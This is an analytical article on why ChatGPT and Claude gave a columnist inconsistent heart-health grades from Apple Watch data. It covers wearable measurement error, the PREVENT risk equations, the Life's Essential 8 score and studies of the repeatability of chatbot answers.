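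FRIEND's percentile tables, which give norms for age and sex, divide people into bands about ten percentiles wide. In the Series 10 study, Lambe and colleagues calculate that an error of 6.25 points moves a person by two or three bands. A 24-point range is nearly four times as wide, so it would cover about eight of the ten bands, if not all of them. This estimate is rough because the bands are not equally wide in points and the two-or-three-band figure comes from a young group.

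Apple (2020) also uses FRIEND to divide Apple Watch users into four fitness levels for their age and sex: low, below average, above average and high. For people under 60, "low" means the bottom fifth. Eight neighbouring bands out of ten would cover at least three of these levels, so the same reading could belong to someone with below-average fitness or to someone who is very fit.

Sizeable errors are common, though errors near the limits are rare by definition. When Lambe and colleagues placed the 35 Series 10 wearers on the FRIEND scale, the watch put 5 in the right band, 12 one band away, and 18, just over half, at least two bands away.

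Claude's D+ for Fowler's VO2 max therefore had a much wider margin of error than a single letter suggests. The studies can't show that the grade was too harsh, because the watch probably underestimated his VO2 max if he is very fit but may have overestimated it if he is unfit. The column doesn't give the watch's reading or his age, which would narrow the possibilities. A careful answer would have given the estimate with its likely range and said that only a laboratory test could confirm it.

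### Heart-rate variability

Tests of the watch support Topol's objection to relying on heart-rate variability.

O’Grady, Lambe and colleagues (2024), in *The Validity of Apple Watch Series 9 and Ultra 2*, asked 39 healthy adults to record their variability every morning for one to two weeks. They lay still for five minutes, wearing the watch and a chest strap that detects the heart's electrical signal. Across 316 recordings, the watch read 8.31 milliseconds too low on average. The average miss in either direction was much larger, at 20.46 milliseconds, or 28.88% of the chest strap's reading. (The researchers also give 20.46 as the standard deviation of the differences. One of the two is probably a slip, so it would be unwise to calculate limits of agreement from it.)

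*Validity of Heart Rate Variability Measured with Apple Watch Series 6* (Bonneval, Wing and colleagues, 2025) compared the watch with an electrocardiogram in 78 adults who rested, talked, watched a film and took a short walk. The error in heart rate variability was about 31% when people lay at rest and 93% when they sat and talked. The watch produced no usable recording in 44% of cases during conversation, compared with 3% at rest. The researchers exported the beat times from Apple Health and calculated variability themselves, so these percentages don't apply directly to the figure the app displays.

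The same watch, on the same wrists, measured resting pulse to within about 1%. Timing errors affect pulse less than heart-rate variability, which measures how much the gaps between beats vary. If the watch places one heartbeat 20 milliseconds too late, the gap before that beat becomes 20 milliseconds too long and the gap after it 20 milliseconds too short. The average gap stays the same, and so does the pulse, but the spread of the gaps changes.

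Even a perfect recording could be misinterpreted. Apple's statistic, the standard deviation of the gaps between heartbeats, is also a standard medical measure when doctors record it over 24 hours. O'Grady and colleagues report that 24-hour values above 100 milliseconds are associated with a lower risk of death, while values below 50 may indicate compromised health. Short recordings at rest correlate poorly with 24-hour ones and may reflect different processes in the body. The watch takes only short recordings, so the 24-hour thresholds don't apply to a reading of 45 in Apple Health, even though the two measures share a name and unit. A chatbot could easily apply them anyway. Whether ChatGPT did so with Fowler's data is unknown, because the column doesn't quote its reasoning.

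### Resting heart rate and the change of watch

Resting heart rate should be the most reliable number in Fowler's record. In the study by O'Grady and colleagues, the watch's readings were off by an average of 3.73 beats per minute, but the high and low errors nearly cancelled out, leaving an average error of less than a tenth of a beat. Those readings came from people who lay still and started a recording. The daily figure in Apple Health also depends on Apple's rules for what counts as rest, so it can change when Apple changes those rules, even if the watch counts every pulse correctly.

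Something like this may explain the swings Fowler saw whenever he changed watches. Apple told him that it keeps improving those measurements. The improvements help someone who wants to know today's heart rate, but they make readings across a ten-year record harder to compare. The changes continue with the Series 12 and Ultra 4, for which Apple published a new heart-rate study in 2026. The5krunner's *Apple Watch 12 heart rate white paper* (2026) calls it one of the best-designed manufacturer studies in the industry, though not a complete one.

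A new watch can make it look as if the wearer's body has changed. For example, if a man's resting heart rate stays at 60 beats per minute for ten years, but his watch reads two beats low for the first five years and its replacement reads two beats high for the next five, his record will jump from 58 to 62 and otherwise stay flat. The best-fitting straight line through all ten years rises by 0.6 beats a year, or 6 over the decade. That is more than the four-beat jump that caused it, and it falsely suggests a steady deterioration. The column doesn't give enough data to tell how much of the increase that ChatGPT warned Fowler about came from the watches.

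An analyst would begin by marking the date of every new watch on the chart. Apple Health labels readings with the device that recorded them, so the dates should be in the data. If a level shifts within a day or two of a switch and is flat before and after it, the watch is the likely cause, since fitness usually changes over weeks. This check can still mislead, because people buy watches when they take up running or after a health scare, when their bodies are changing too.

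The analyst could then give each watch its own starting level and look for a trend that they share:

$$r_t=a_{\text{watch}}+b\,t+e_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the resting heart rate on day $t$, $a_{\text{watch}}$ is the level for the watch in use that day, $b$ is the change per day and $e_t$ is the remaining noise. Because $a_{\text{watch}}$ accounts for the jumps between watches, $b$ measures only change that occurred while the man wore the same watch. In the example above, $b$ is zero. However, a real change that coincides with a new watch is also included in $a_{\text{watch}}$ and not in $b$.

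The best way to measure the offset between an old watch and its replacement is to keep the old one and wear both for a few weeks. Failing that, the wearer can compare the watch data with an independent source, such as the pulse readings in his medical records. ChatGPT had access to Fowler's medical records by the time it gave him a D, but the column doesn't mention any such comparison.

VO2 max estimates have the same weakness, caused by software changes as well as new hardware. Apple introduced the estimates in September 2017, so they can cover at most about the last eight years of Fowler's decade of data. By the end of 2020, Apple had replaced the algorithm, extended it to less fit people and begun using ordinary walks as well as workouts. According to Apple's support page, the Health app sometimes offers to recalculate old estimates. A user who declines may have a record that mixes two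 methods.

The information a wearer enters in the phone can have an even larger effect. In Apple's validation group, the fitness estimates for people on beta blockers and similar heart drugs were 11.8 points too high when the algorithm ignored the medication and 1.6 points too high when it accounted for it. Someone who starts a beta blocker and doesn't record it in the app could therefore appear to have become much fitter.

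Switching brands can also change the reading. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* reports a treadmill comparison in which Google's Pixel Watch 3 underestimated VO2 max by only 0.53 points on average, with limits of agreement from 12.56 points too low to 11.50 too high. The volunteers were different, so the comparison with Apple's watch is loose. But an Apple user who switched to the Pixel might see their estimate rise five or six points immediately. According to figures Apple cites, a training programme of 6 to 12 weeks typically adds 5 to 10%, or two to four points for someone who starts at 40.

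### What a trend on one watch can show

Many of these errors matter less to someone who compares his readings only with his own past readings from the same watch. If a man's maximum heart rate is ten beats above the average for his age, the watch will underestimate his VO2 max by about the same amount each year, so the error mostly cancels when he compares one year with the next.

What remains is the variation from one estimate to the next. Apple calculated it for each person in its validation group who had at least five estimates. The median standard deviation was 1.2 points, and for nine people in ten it was no more than 2.6. With a standard deviation of 1.2, two single readings can easily differ by

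$$1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times1.2\approx3.3$$

points when nothing has changed. A rise from 40 to 42 between two runs is therefore no evidence of better fitness. The same rise between two monthly averages is more convincing, provided that the wearer has not also changed his medication, his usual route or the season in which he runs.

However, steady readings don't prove that the watch tracks real changes in fitness. The algorithm also uses age, sex, height and weight, which barely change from month to month. If it relies heavily on them, a person's estimates will be consistent partly because they respond too little to training. The narrow gap between the estimates for fit and unfit people in the Series 7 study would be consistent with that explanation. To test it, researchers would have to measure the same people in the laboratory before and after their fitness changed. Lambe and colleagues know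 of no independent study that has checked even how reliable the estimates are over time.

Trends in resting heart rate are more reliable, because the watch measures the pulse directly. If the daily figure rises by eight beats per minute over two months on one watch, with no software update in between, something about the wearer has probably changed, though the cause may be an infection, poor sleep or a new drug. O'Grady and colleagues also see some value in heart rate variability trends on a single watch, but advise caution about the absolute numbers.

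For Fowler, this would mean splitting his record by watch and checking whether his heart rate rose or fell within each part. The data he handed over may well have been good enough for that.

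## How doctors estimate heart risk, and whether the F was wrong

The F and the doctor's verdict contradict each other only if they refer to the same thing. Fowler's doctor was talking about the risk of a heart attack. When doctors call that risk low, they usually mean that someone with the patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol has a low chance of falling ill within a set number of years. Under current US guidelines, doctors should estimate that chance with PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association released in 2023.

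### How a risk equation is made

Researchers record measurements from people with no known heart disease and follow them for years to see who has a heart attack or stroke. They then fit a formula by adjusting the weight of each measurement until the predicted risks match what happened as closely as possible. Because a formula can fit chance patterns in one group too closely, they also test it on different people.

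In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024) fitted the equations to data from 3.28 million US adults aged 30 to 79 and tested them on another 3.33 million. Over an average of 4.8 years, 211,515 of these people developed cardiovascular disease, defined here as heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. Men and women have separate equations. The inputs are age, cholesterol, systolic blood pressure (the upper number), kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and whether the person takes drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. The heart failure version also uses body mass index. None of the equations uses VO2 max, resting heart rate or heart-rate variability.

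The C-statistic measures how well the PREVENT equations rank people by risk. Among pairs of people in which one fell ill before the other, it is the share in which the equation gave that person the higher risk. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect equation 1. In the test groups, the median was 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men, so PREVENT ranks about one in four pairs of men in the wrong order.

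PREVENT's average predictions are better than its rankings. It can estimate fairly well how many people out of a hundred will fall ill, but not which ones. Khan and colleagues sorted people into ten groups by predicted risk and compared each group's prediction with the share who fell ill. A slope of 1 would mean that observed risk rose exactly in step with predicted risk, and the median slopes were 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men.

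In *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) compared PREVENT's estimates with deaths among people who took part in a national health survey between 1999 and 2010. Among participants whose ten-year outcome was known, 12,933 had an estimated risk below 5%, and 43 of them (about 1 in 300) died of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Of the 4,898 with an estimated risk of 10% or more, 638 (about 1 in 8) did. A low estimate is therefore no guarantee, but PREVENT does separate people whose prospects differ greatly.

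### One man's risk

Take an invented man of 50 with a systolic pressure of 120, total cholesterol of 200 milligrams per decilitre and 50 of HDL, the kind of cholesterol that goes with lower risk. His kidneys are healthy. He has no diabetes, does not smoke and takes no medication for blood pressure or cholesterol. PREVENT adds up his measurements, each with its own weight, into a number *x* and converts it into a risk:

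$$\text{risk}=\frac{e^{x}}{1+e^{x}}$$

MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, lists the weights. For men, *x* starts at -3.031, the value for a 55-year-old non-smoker with a systolic pressure of 130 and unremarkable blood tests. That man's ten-year risk is 4.6%. The invented man is five years younger, which subtracts 0.384, and his lower blood pressure subtracts another 0.194. His slightly worse cholesterol adds 0.040.

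$$x=-3.031-0.384-0.194+0.040\approx-3.57$$

His ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is therefore 2.7%, or 1.9% if heart failure is excluded. The US cholesterol guideline of March 2026 uses the narrower measure and counts anything under 3% as low. The American Heart Association suggests telling patients how many out of 100 people like them may fall ill, which for him would be about three.

If he smoked, his estimated heart risk would rise from 2.7% to 4.4%. If he didn't smoke but had a systolic pressure of 150, it would be 4.8%. With both, it would be 7.6%, and adding diabetes would bring it to 16.5%. If only his age changed, to 65, his risk would be 8.6%.

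Age changes estimated risk more than cholesterol or blood pressure does. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, calculated that a man with average measurements has a ten-year risk of 0.7% at 30 and 22.8% at 79. For an otherwise average man of 50, moving total cholesterol across the full range the equations allow raises the risk from 2.6% to 4.1%. Changes in blood pressure can raise it from 2.3% to 11.9%.

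When ChatGPT failed to retain Fowler's age and gender, it lacked the most important input and had no basis for choosing the right equation. The association's online calculator gives no estimate if a required input is missing. By that rule, nobody could have calculated Fowler's risk from the watch data behind the F, because it included neither his cholesterol nor his kidney function.

Fowler's column does not say whether his doctor used an equation. In January 2026, the association still told doctors to use the older Pooled Cohort Equations when deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol drugs. According to MDCalc, PREVENT's estimates are generally 40 to 50% lower for the same person, so a man with a low risk on the older equations would very probably have a low risk on PREVENT too.

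### A score for heart health

The heart association also publishes a score closer to what Fowler asked for. Life's Essential 8 rates heart health from 0 to 100 by averaging eight components, each scored on the same scale. A score of 80 or more counts as high, 50 to 79 as moderate and below 50 as low. With some assumed habits added, the invented man would score as follows.

| Component | The invented man | Points |
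|---|---|---|
| Diet | Middling on a questionnaire about Mediterranean-style eating | 50 |
| Physical activity | 75 minutes of moderate exercise a week | 60 |
| Nicotine | Never smoked, no smoker at home | 100 |
| Sleep | 7.5 hours a night | 100 |
| Body mass index | 27 | 70 |
| Blood lipids | Cholesterol other than HDL of 150 | 60 |
| Blood glucose | Normal | 100 |
| Blood pressure | 120/75 | 75 |
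| **Average** | | **77** |

His low risk and moderate score are both correct, because PREVENT estimates his chance of illness, while Life's Essential 8 measures how far his habits and test results are from ideal. If he doubled his exercise to 150 minutes, his score would rise to 82, which counts as high, but his PREVENT risk would not change until his blood pressure or cholesterol did. If he kept the same habits and measurements until he was 65, his score would still be 77, but his ten-year risk would have tripled.

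The association's experts admitted that the point values are somewhat arbitrary, but researchers have compared this kind of score with people's later health. Across nine cohort studies of an earlier, seven-component version, people who met most of the ideals had about a fifth of the cardiovascular disease risk of those who met two or fewer. Nobody has published such a comparison for ChatGPT's grades.

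By the time ChatGPT gave Fowler a D, it had enough data to fill in at least five of the eight components of Life's Essential 8. His watch supplied his activity and sleep, and his records supplied his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. ChatGPT could have asked him about the rest. The score does not include VO2 max or heart-rate variability, which dominated ChatGPT's answer.

### The test that neither chatbot suggested

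PREVENT also leaves out lipoprotein(a), the largely inherited particle that Fowler's doctor decided to measure. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of the March cholesterol guideline, puts numbers on what it adds. A level of 125 nanomoles per litre goes with about 1.4 times the usual risk of disease from clogged arteries, and a level of 250 with twice the risk. Doubling the invented man's 1.9% would bring him to just under 4%, which is no longer low under the guideline, and his doctor could consider a cholesterol drug. (The multiplication is rough, since PREVENT's averages already include people with high levels.)

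About 20% of people worldwide have a raised Lp(a) level, according to pharmaphorum's *Novartis hit as Lp(a) drug fails cardio outcomes trial*. Ordinary cholesterol results don't show it. No approved drug lowers it, so a doctor who finds a high level treats the patient's other risk factors more aggressively, starting with LDL cholesterol.

The guideline recommends that every adult have the test at least once. HCPLive's *Expert Insights* (2026) notes that this is a first for a US guideline and that the advice is Class I, the strongest kind. The guideline came out on 13 March, some weeks after Fowler's column, so it would be unfair to blame either chatbot for not following it. But the case for the test was already available in January. The National Lipid Association had recommended in 2024 that every adult be tested once, and the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management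 of Dyslipidemia* (2026) explains that the new guideline draws on evidence only up to late 2024.

According to the story as printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Fowler's doctor told him that a closer look at his heart should include another check of his lipids, and added lipoprotein(a) to that blood test. This resembles the sequence in the guideline, under which doctors calculate a risk, adjust it for what the equation omits and, if the decision is still unclear, consider a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries. ChatGPT could have suggested the lipoprotein(a) test when Fowler asked for health recommendations in his first question, but it told him to ask his doctor about his resting heart rate instead.

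A man with an unknown lipoprotein(a) level may have a higher risk than his other results suggest, so the omission, if anything, supports the F rather than showing it was wrong. The column does not report the result of Fowler's test.

### The case for a low grade

The best defence of ChatGPT's answer is that PREVENT leaves out fitness too. Lambe and colleagues point out that VO2 max predicts cardiovascular events and that fitter people have markedly lower death rates from all causes. In 2016 the American Heart Association proposed that doctors treat fitness as a vital sign, like pulse or blood pressure. A man with good blood tests and very poor fitness may well have worse prospects than his PREVENT result suggests, and a reviewer who looked only at the blood tests would miss this.

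Fowler also asked about "heart health and longevity", which covers more than the risk of a heart attack in the next few years. The invented man's risk is 2.7% over ten years but 17.8% over thirty. He is not unusual. *Advancing Risk Prediction for Cardiovascular Disease*, an article for family doctors, says that nearly half of adults with a low ten-year risk have a high thirty-year risk. Even if Fowler's doctor is right about the near future, Fowler could still have reason to change his habits.

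A harsh grade is not absurd in itself. US adults averaged 64.7 on Life's Essential 8 in surveys from 2013 to 2018, according to MLO's *AHA metrics report only 1 in 5 people in the U.S*. Many American schools would give that score a D. Grading heart health against an ideal will produce many low marks, including for people whose doctors see no cause for alarm.

This defence works better for the D than for the F. On the same school scale, an F means a score below 60. ChatGPT had praised Fowler's sleep and activity, and if that praise was worth full marks for both, his other six components would have had to average under 47 to pull the total below 60:

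$$\frac{8\times60-2\times100}{6}\approx46.7$$

A man who smoked, ate poorly and had high blood pressure could score that badly, but a doctor probably wouldn't call his risk of a heart attack very low.

The argument from fitness has a different weakness, which is that the only evidence that Fowler is unfit is a watch estimate that can be off by ten points or more. Low VO2 max predicts earlier death, but a low reading on a watch is weaker evidence of danger because some of the people who get one are fit. ChatGPT gave Fowler a failing grade when it could have said that the estimate was low and that a proper test would be worthwhile if he also got out of breath easily. It still relied heavily on the watch estimate after his blood pressure and cholesterol became available, even though those measures have far better evidence behind them.

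As far as the column shows, ChatGPT did not say that it was grading fitness or heart risk over the next thirty years, so anyone defending the F has to supply a meaning after the fact. A simple score can be more specific. The American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Quickstart Guide*, dated April 2026, describes a "PREVENT-Age", which converts a person's predicted risk into an equivalent age for the heart, and a percentile for thirty-year risk. In its example, a 45-year-old woman with a thirty-year risk of 23% is at the 93rd percentile, meaning her risk is higher than that of about 93 in 100 women her age. This may alarm her as much as an F would, but she and her doctor can check it.

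### How wrong the F was

The F was probably wrong as an estimate of Fowler's risk of a heart attack in the coming years. His doctor, who knew his history, thought the risk was low. If a low-risk man gets an F, no lower grade is left for the invented man's counterpart who smokes, has diabetes and a systolic pressure of 150, and is at six times the invented man's risk.

The F was probably wrong, but the published evidence can't confirm it. The column omits Fowler's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney function, which readers would need to estimate his risk with PREVENT. A result of 2% would have made the F very hard to defend, while 8% would have made the doctor's reassurance look optimistic.

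As a grade for fitness or life expectancy, the F is better described as unfounded than false. A doctor's view of Fowler's heart attack risk is little evidence of how fit he is or how likely he is to die of something else, and he may be less fit than he thinks. But ChatGPT had no good grounds for the F however fit he is, and it withdrew the grade as soon as he objected. Topol's description of the analysis as "baseless" is therefore better supported than the claim that Fowler's heart deserved a B or an A.

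### What a model trained on outcomes would need

Topol told Fowler that the job calls for a dedicated AI model that allows for noise and weaknesses in body data and connects the data to people's eventual health. Scientists have been working on this for years, and Fowler took part in one such study in 2020, with an Oura ring. In effect, Topol was asking for PREVENT's method with a watch record among the inputs. Researchers would collect the records, wait to see who falls ill, fit the model and test it on other people.

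Collecting enough cases would take many participants and several years. About 3.2% of the people in the PREVENT data developed cardiovascular disease during follow-up. At the same rate, a study of 100,000 watch wearers would see about 3,200 cases in nearly five years, and probably fewer if people who buy such watches are younger or healthier than average. Many wearers would also change watches during the study, and the model would have to account for the resulting jumps in the data.

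The fair test of watch data is how much it improves a prediction that already uses age, blood pressure and cholesterol. If a model that used only watch data reached a C-statistic of 0.76 in men, about the same as PREVENT, it might have done so largely by inferring each man's age from his pulse and movement, and his doctor already knows his age. Improvements over the standard measures tend to be small. When Khan and colleagues added a urine test for kidney damage, a measure of long-term blood sugar and an index of neighbourhood deprivation, all three together raised the C-statistic by only 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men. Fitness might add more, since it captures something the blood tests don't, but a noisy estimate of fitness would lose part of that advantage.

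Even a model that predicted well enough to pass this test would not show that a wearer who improved his numbers would live longer. Lipoprotein(a), for example, predicts heart disease well enough for a guideline to recommend testing every adult. But Novartis (2026) announced on 4 September that its drug pelacarsen had lowered lipoprotein(a) in a large trial without reducing heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events compared with a placebo.

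## Why the same data received different grades

Fowler could see his question and the letter grade, but not the steps between them. Even with the same data, two conversations can diverge at any of those steps. OpenAI has publicly described a few of them, and outsiders have to infer the rest from how similar products work.

### From the question to the grade

A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time, including the user's question, the company's standing instructions and any data that the software adds. Fowler's 6 million heartbeat measurements would not fit, because even at five characters each they would come to 30 million characters. The longest prompts sent to commercial models in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) were about 500,000 characters. So some software almost certainly selected or summarised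 Fowler's record before it reached the model.

OpenAI has confirmed this only in outline. At the January launch, it wrote that ChatGPT could automatically refer to connected information when relevant, and a vice president later mentioned the custom code that organises the data. The company has not published how its software determines what is relevant or what its summaries contain.

Google's researchers have published more about a comparable product. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental chatbot that answered questions about Fitbit data. Its software first worked out which measurements the user meant, over what period, and whether to calculate something like an average. It then fetched the data and ran the analysis, and the model wrote an explanation from the results. In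 a later version, the model could also write new code for unusual calculations after seeing the layout of the data table and its first few rows.

If ChatGPT Health works in a similar way, the software could summarize the data in several ways when a user asks for a grade "over the last decade." It might compare yearly averages, compare the first month with the latest one, or focus on the past 90 days because they show the user's current condition. The model would then grade whichever summary it received.

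A chatbot may also use only some of what it remembers about a user. Google's later version keeps short notes from earlier conversations, retrieves only those that seem relevant to the new question, and drops any that have expired. If ChatGPT did something similar in January, it could have had a note of Fowler's age and still answered without using it. That is also an inference. OpenAI does say on its current help page that ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from synced data, so ChatGPT does not automatically remember a fact in a medical record.

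The last step is sampling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an AI company's technical article, uses ChatGPT as its example. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Then it repeats the process for the next piece. Suppose that when the model reaches the letter grade, it gives D a probability of 45%, C 30%, F 15% and B 10%. The chance that two conversations produce the same letter is then

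$$0.45^2+0.30^2+0.15^2+0.10^2=0.325$$

or about one in three. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 would raise D's share to 62%, and at 0 the software would always pick D. Users of the ordinary chat apps can't change it.

The model usually writes several sentences before it gives the grade, and each one affects what follows. If it calls a VO2 max "poor" in one conversation and "slightly below average" in another, an F becomes more likely in the first, so a small difference early in the answer can change the grade by a whole letter.

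### Four possible causes

Random sampling affects every answer, so it probably contributed to all the changes Fowler saw, including Claude's movement between C and B-. It explains ChatGPT's range from F to B less well. Sampling can produce both grades only if the model assigns each a reasonable probability, and a model that does so for the same man has no consistent standard for the grade.

The software may also have retrieved different data each time. Fowler noticed that ChatGPT sometimes left out blood tests it had access to, and OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT might weigh connected sources differently between conversations. This can still happen in the current version, and OpenAI advises users to type "@Health" if ChatGPT doesn't use their connected data when they expect it to.

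According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, some conversations also lacked basic details, including Fowler's age. Without his age, a model must either estimate it or compare him with adults in general, and its approach may vary between conversations.

Finally, Fowler gave the chatbots no grading scale, so ChatGPT had to make one up in each conversation. Even the longer prompt that MedCity News quotes, which includes a request for "component scores", doesn't specify the components or their weights.

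The column doesn't give enough information to separate these causes, because each new conversation repeated all the steps and Fowler doesn't show what data reached the model. A D could have been an unusually low grade that random sampling produced from a full set of data, or a typical grade for data without his cholesterol. The causes may also overlap, since the model may write the request for data, in which case random sampling also affects which data come back.

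A tester could separate these causes by removing one at a time. The tester could first paste the same one-page summary of the data, including age and gender, into each new conversation with nothing else connected. This would rule out missing details and differences in retrieval. If the grades still ranged from F to B, the tester could add a written scoring rule. Most of the remaining variation would then come from sampling. OpenAI could learn more by checking what its software sent to the model, but it has not published such an analysis.

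### How weights change the grade

An invented example shows how much depends on the missing scale. A man scores 40 out of 100 for fitness, 50 for heart-rate variability, 90 for blood pressure and 85 for cholesterol. In one conversation, the chatbot gives these measures weights of 60, 20, 10 and 10%:

$$0.6\times40+0.2\times50+0.1\times90+0.1\times85=51.5$$

On the usual American school scale, that is an F. In the next conversation it uses 20, 10, 35 and 35%:

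$$0.2\times40+0.1\times50+0.35\times90+0.35\times85=74.25$$

That is a C. The man's data are the same and both sums are correct.

The grade can move further. Let *w* be the combined weight of the two watch measures, and suppose that each pair of measures splits its weight equally. The watch pair averages 45 and the other pair 87.5, so the total is

$$45w+87.5(1-w)=87.5-42.5w$$

He gets an F if the watch measures carry more than about 65% of the weight, and a B if they carry less than about 18%. No choice of *w* gives him an A. The range from F to B matches Fowler's only because of the numbers in the example. Shifting a tenth of the weight from one pair to the other changes the total by 4.25 points, which may change the grade by one letter. Moving from an F to a B would require shifting nearly half the weight.

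Leaving out data has the same effect as changing the weights. If the chatbot uses the second set of weights but omits cholesterol, and scales up the other weights to compensate, the total falls from 74.25 to 68.5, a D. If it also omits blood pressure, the total is 43.3, an F. Someone who saw only the grades could not tell whether the chatbot had changed the weight it gave cholesterol or had never received the cholesterol data.

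The weights matter only because the man's scores are uneven. Someone who scores 85 on all four measures gets 85 whatever the weights are.

A chatbot also has to choose how to score each component. It might give the man a 40 for fitness because he is fitter than 40% of men his age. Another chatbot could reasonably consider the same fitness level close to average and give it a 70.

### Experiments with repeated questions

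In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) found that ChatGPT changed its weights in almost exactly this way. They generated 10,000 imaginary patients from the seven yes-or-no questions in the TIMI score, which doctors use to judge the risk from chest pain. Each "yes" adds one point. They uploaded the same patients to a September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 in five separate sessions, each time asking for every patient's risk score and the weights behind it.

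Overall, ChatGPT's scores correlated well with the real TIMI scores (0.898, where 1 would be perfect), but they differed from TIMI in 45% of cases. When the researchers repeated the exercise with HEART, another chest-pain score, ChatGPT's scores differed in 48% of cases. The scores differed because ChatGPT's weights for the same answers changed from session to session. In the published weights, recent aspirin use added 0.70 points in one session and subtracted 0.35 in another. A patient whose only two "yes" answers were for changes on the electrocardiogram and a positive blood test for heart damage has a TIMI score of 2, but ChatGPT's weights would give him anywhere from 1.40 to 2.80, depending on the session.

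ChatGPT's scores varied more when it had more details to consider. For a third set of patients, Heston and Lewis supplied 44 details from the history and physical examination and no test results. Patients who averaged 4 out of 10 across the five sessions had individual scores from 2 to 9. All five sessions produced the same general type of diagnosis, such as heart or lung, in only 5% of cases. The imaginary patients had random combinations of symptoms, which may have made them harder to classify than real ones, and the model is now very old. But the task resembles Fowler's more closely than most later experiments do, because ChatGPT had to decide how much weight to give each detail.

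Experiments published in 2026 generally found steadier answers, though most used narrower tasks. Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, tested four chatbots between 16 and 21 January, around the time of Fowler's test. Each chatbot classified 20 written cases by how ill the patient was before surgery, nine times per case, always in a new conversation. When a chatbot changed its answer, it usually moved to a neighbouring class.

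In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots the same 150 questions about breathing problems twice, first in early July and then about ten days later. Doctors judged whether both answers to each question would lead a patient to do the same thing. ChatGPT-5.5's answers contradicted each other on one question and differed in a way that mattered on eight others.

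Two other experiments asked each triage question three times. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* used 50 cases, and *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* used 3,831 referrals to eye doctors. Suzuki asked models whether documents for blood glucose meters met a requirement, and sent each request, unchanged, five times in a day.

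| Task | Model | Cases | Times asked | Cases with a consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency of eye referrals | ChatGPT 4o | 3,831 | 3 | 72% |
| Illness before surgery | ChatGPT-5.2 | 20 | 9 | 90% |
| Illness before surgery | Claude 4 Sonnet | 20 | 9 | 100% |
| Urgency of urology cases | ChatGPT | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| Urgency of urology cases | Claude | 50 | 3 | 78% |
| Advice on breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 150 | 2 | 94% |
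| Device documents | GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 5 | 91% |
| Device documents | Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 5 | 84% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the number of attempts differs. Claude was the more consistent chatbot in one medical experiment and the less consistent in another, so its narrower range in Fowler's test is little evidence of how the two products compare in general.

In all of these experiments, the model received the complete case as text, and in most it chose from a few defined categories. This removed most of the variation caused by retrieval, missing details and the lack of a scale. The remaining variation was usually modest, which suggests that sampling alone did not change Fowler's grade from an F to a B. The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments tested a request for a heart grade.

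A newer model can be less consistent than an older one. *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology* measured how consistently each model answered the same questions about eye medicine over three attempts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.842 and the later GPT-5 scored 0.668.

A current model can give different answers to the same request even when it has all the evidence. One of Suzuki's requests was to check whether a study included at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times. The two definite answers cited different studies within the same document. Over all 70 requests, the model changed its verdict on 11 and the passages it cited on 23, so the cited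 passages sometimes changed when the verdict did not.

These experiments provide less evidence about systems that search a patient's records. According to *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), earlier studies of repeatability in medicine scored only single answers, such as a triage level or a summary of a note. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) comes closer to testing record search. It reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about clinical records, including whether a patient in intensive care would die within 24 hours. The average scores stayed within about one point from run to run. But between any two runs, the scores on roughly 8 to 20% of questions changed, which a company that checked only the averages would miss.

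Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked ChatGPT's health feature 42 patients' questions three times each in August, with no records or apps connected. They listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts that each answer added to the question. On average, about 65% of the concepts in any pair of answers appeared in both, much the same as for ordinary ChatGPT. The answers therefore varied noticeably even without watch data, though the differences weren't necessarily errors, since two good answers may mention different tests. Pu and colleagues also point out that researchers can't test the connected version at scale, because OpenAI doesn't offer it through the interface they use for automated testing.

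### What each remedy would fix

If ChatGPT had to use the same published score every time, such as Life's Essential 8, it could no longer give VO2 max most of the weight in one conversation and little in the next. But a fixed formula still needs the right inputs. In *Discrepancy Between Clinician and Research Assistant in TIMI Score Calculation (TRIAGED CPU)*, emergency staff and researchers separately calculated the TIMI score for 501 real patients. Their scores matched for only 213 patients (42.5%), and for 66 of those they had reached the same total from different answers. They disagreed more often than ChatGPT-4 did with TIMI, but they had recorded different facts about the patient, while ChatGPT had the same facts each time.

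Doing the calculation in code would prevent arithmetic mistakes and make it easy to average millions of readings, but the model would still have to choose what to calculate. Heston and Lewis used a ChatGPT feature that writes and runs code, and the weights still changed from session to session. To get the same result every time, a company would have to write the code once and reuse it, including the rules for which dates to use and how to treat missing readings.

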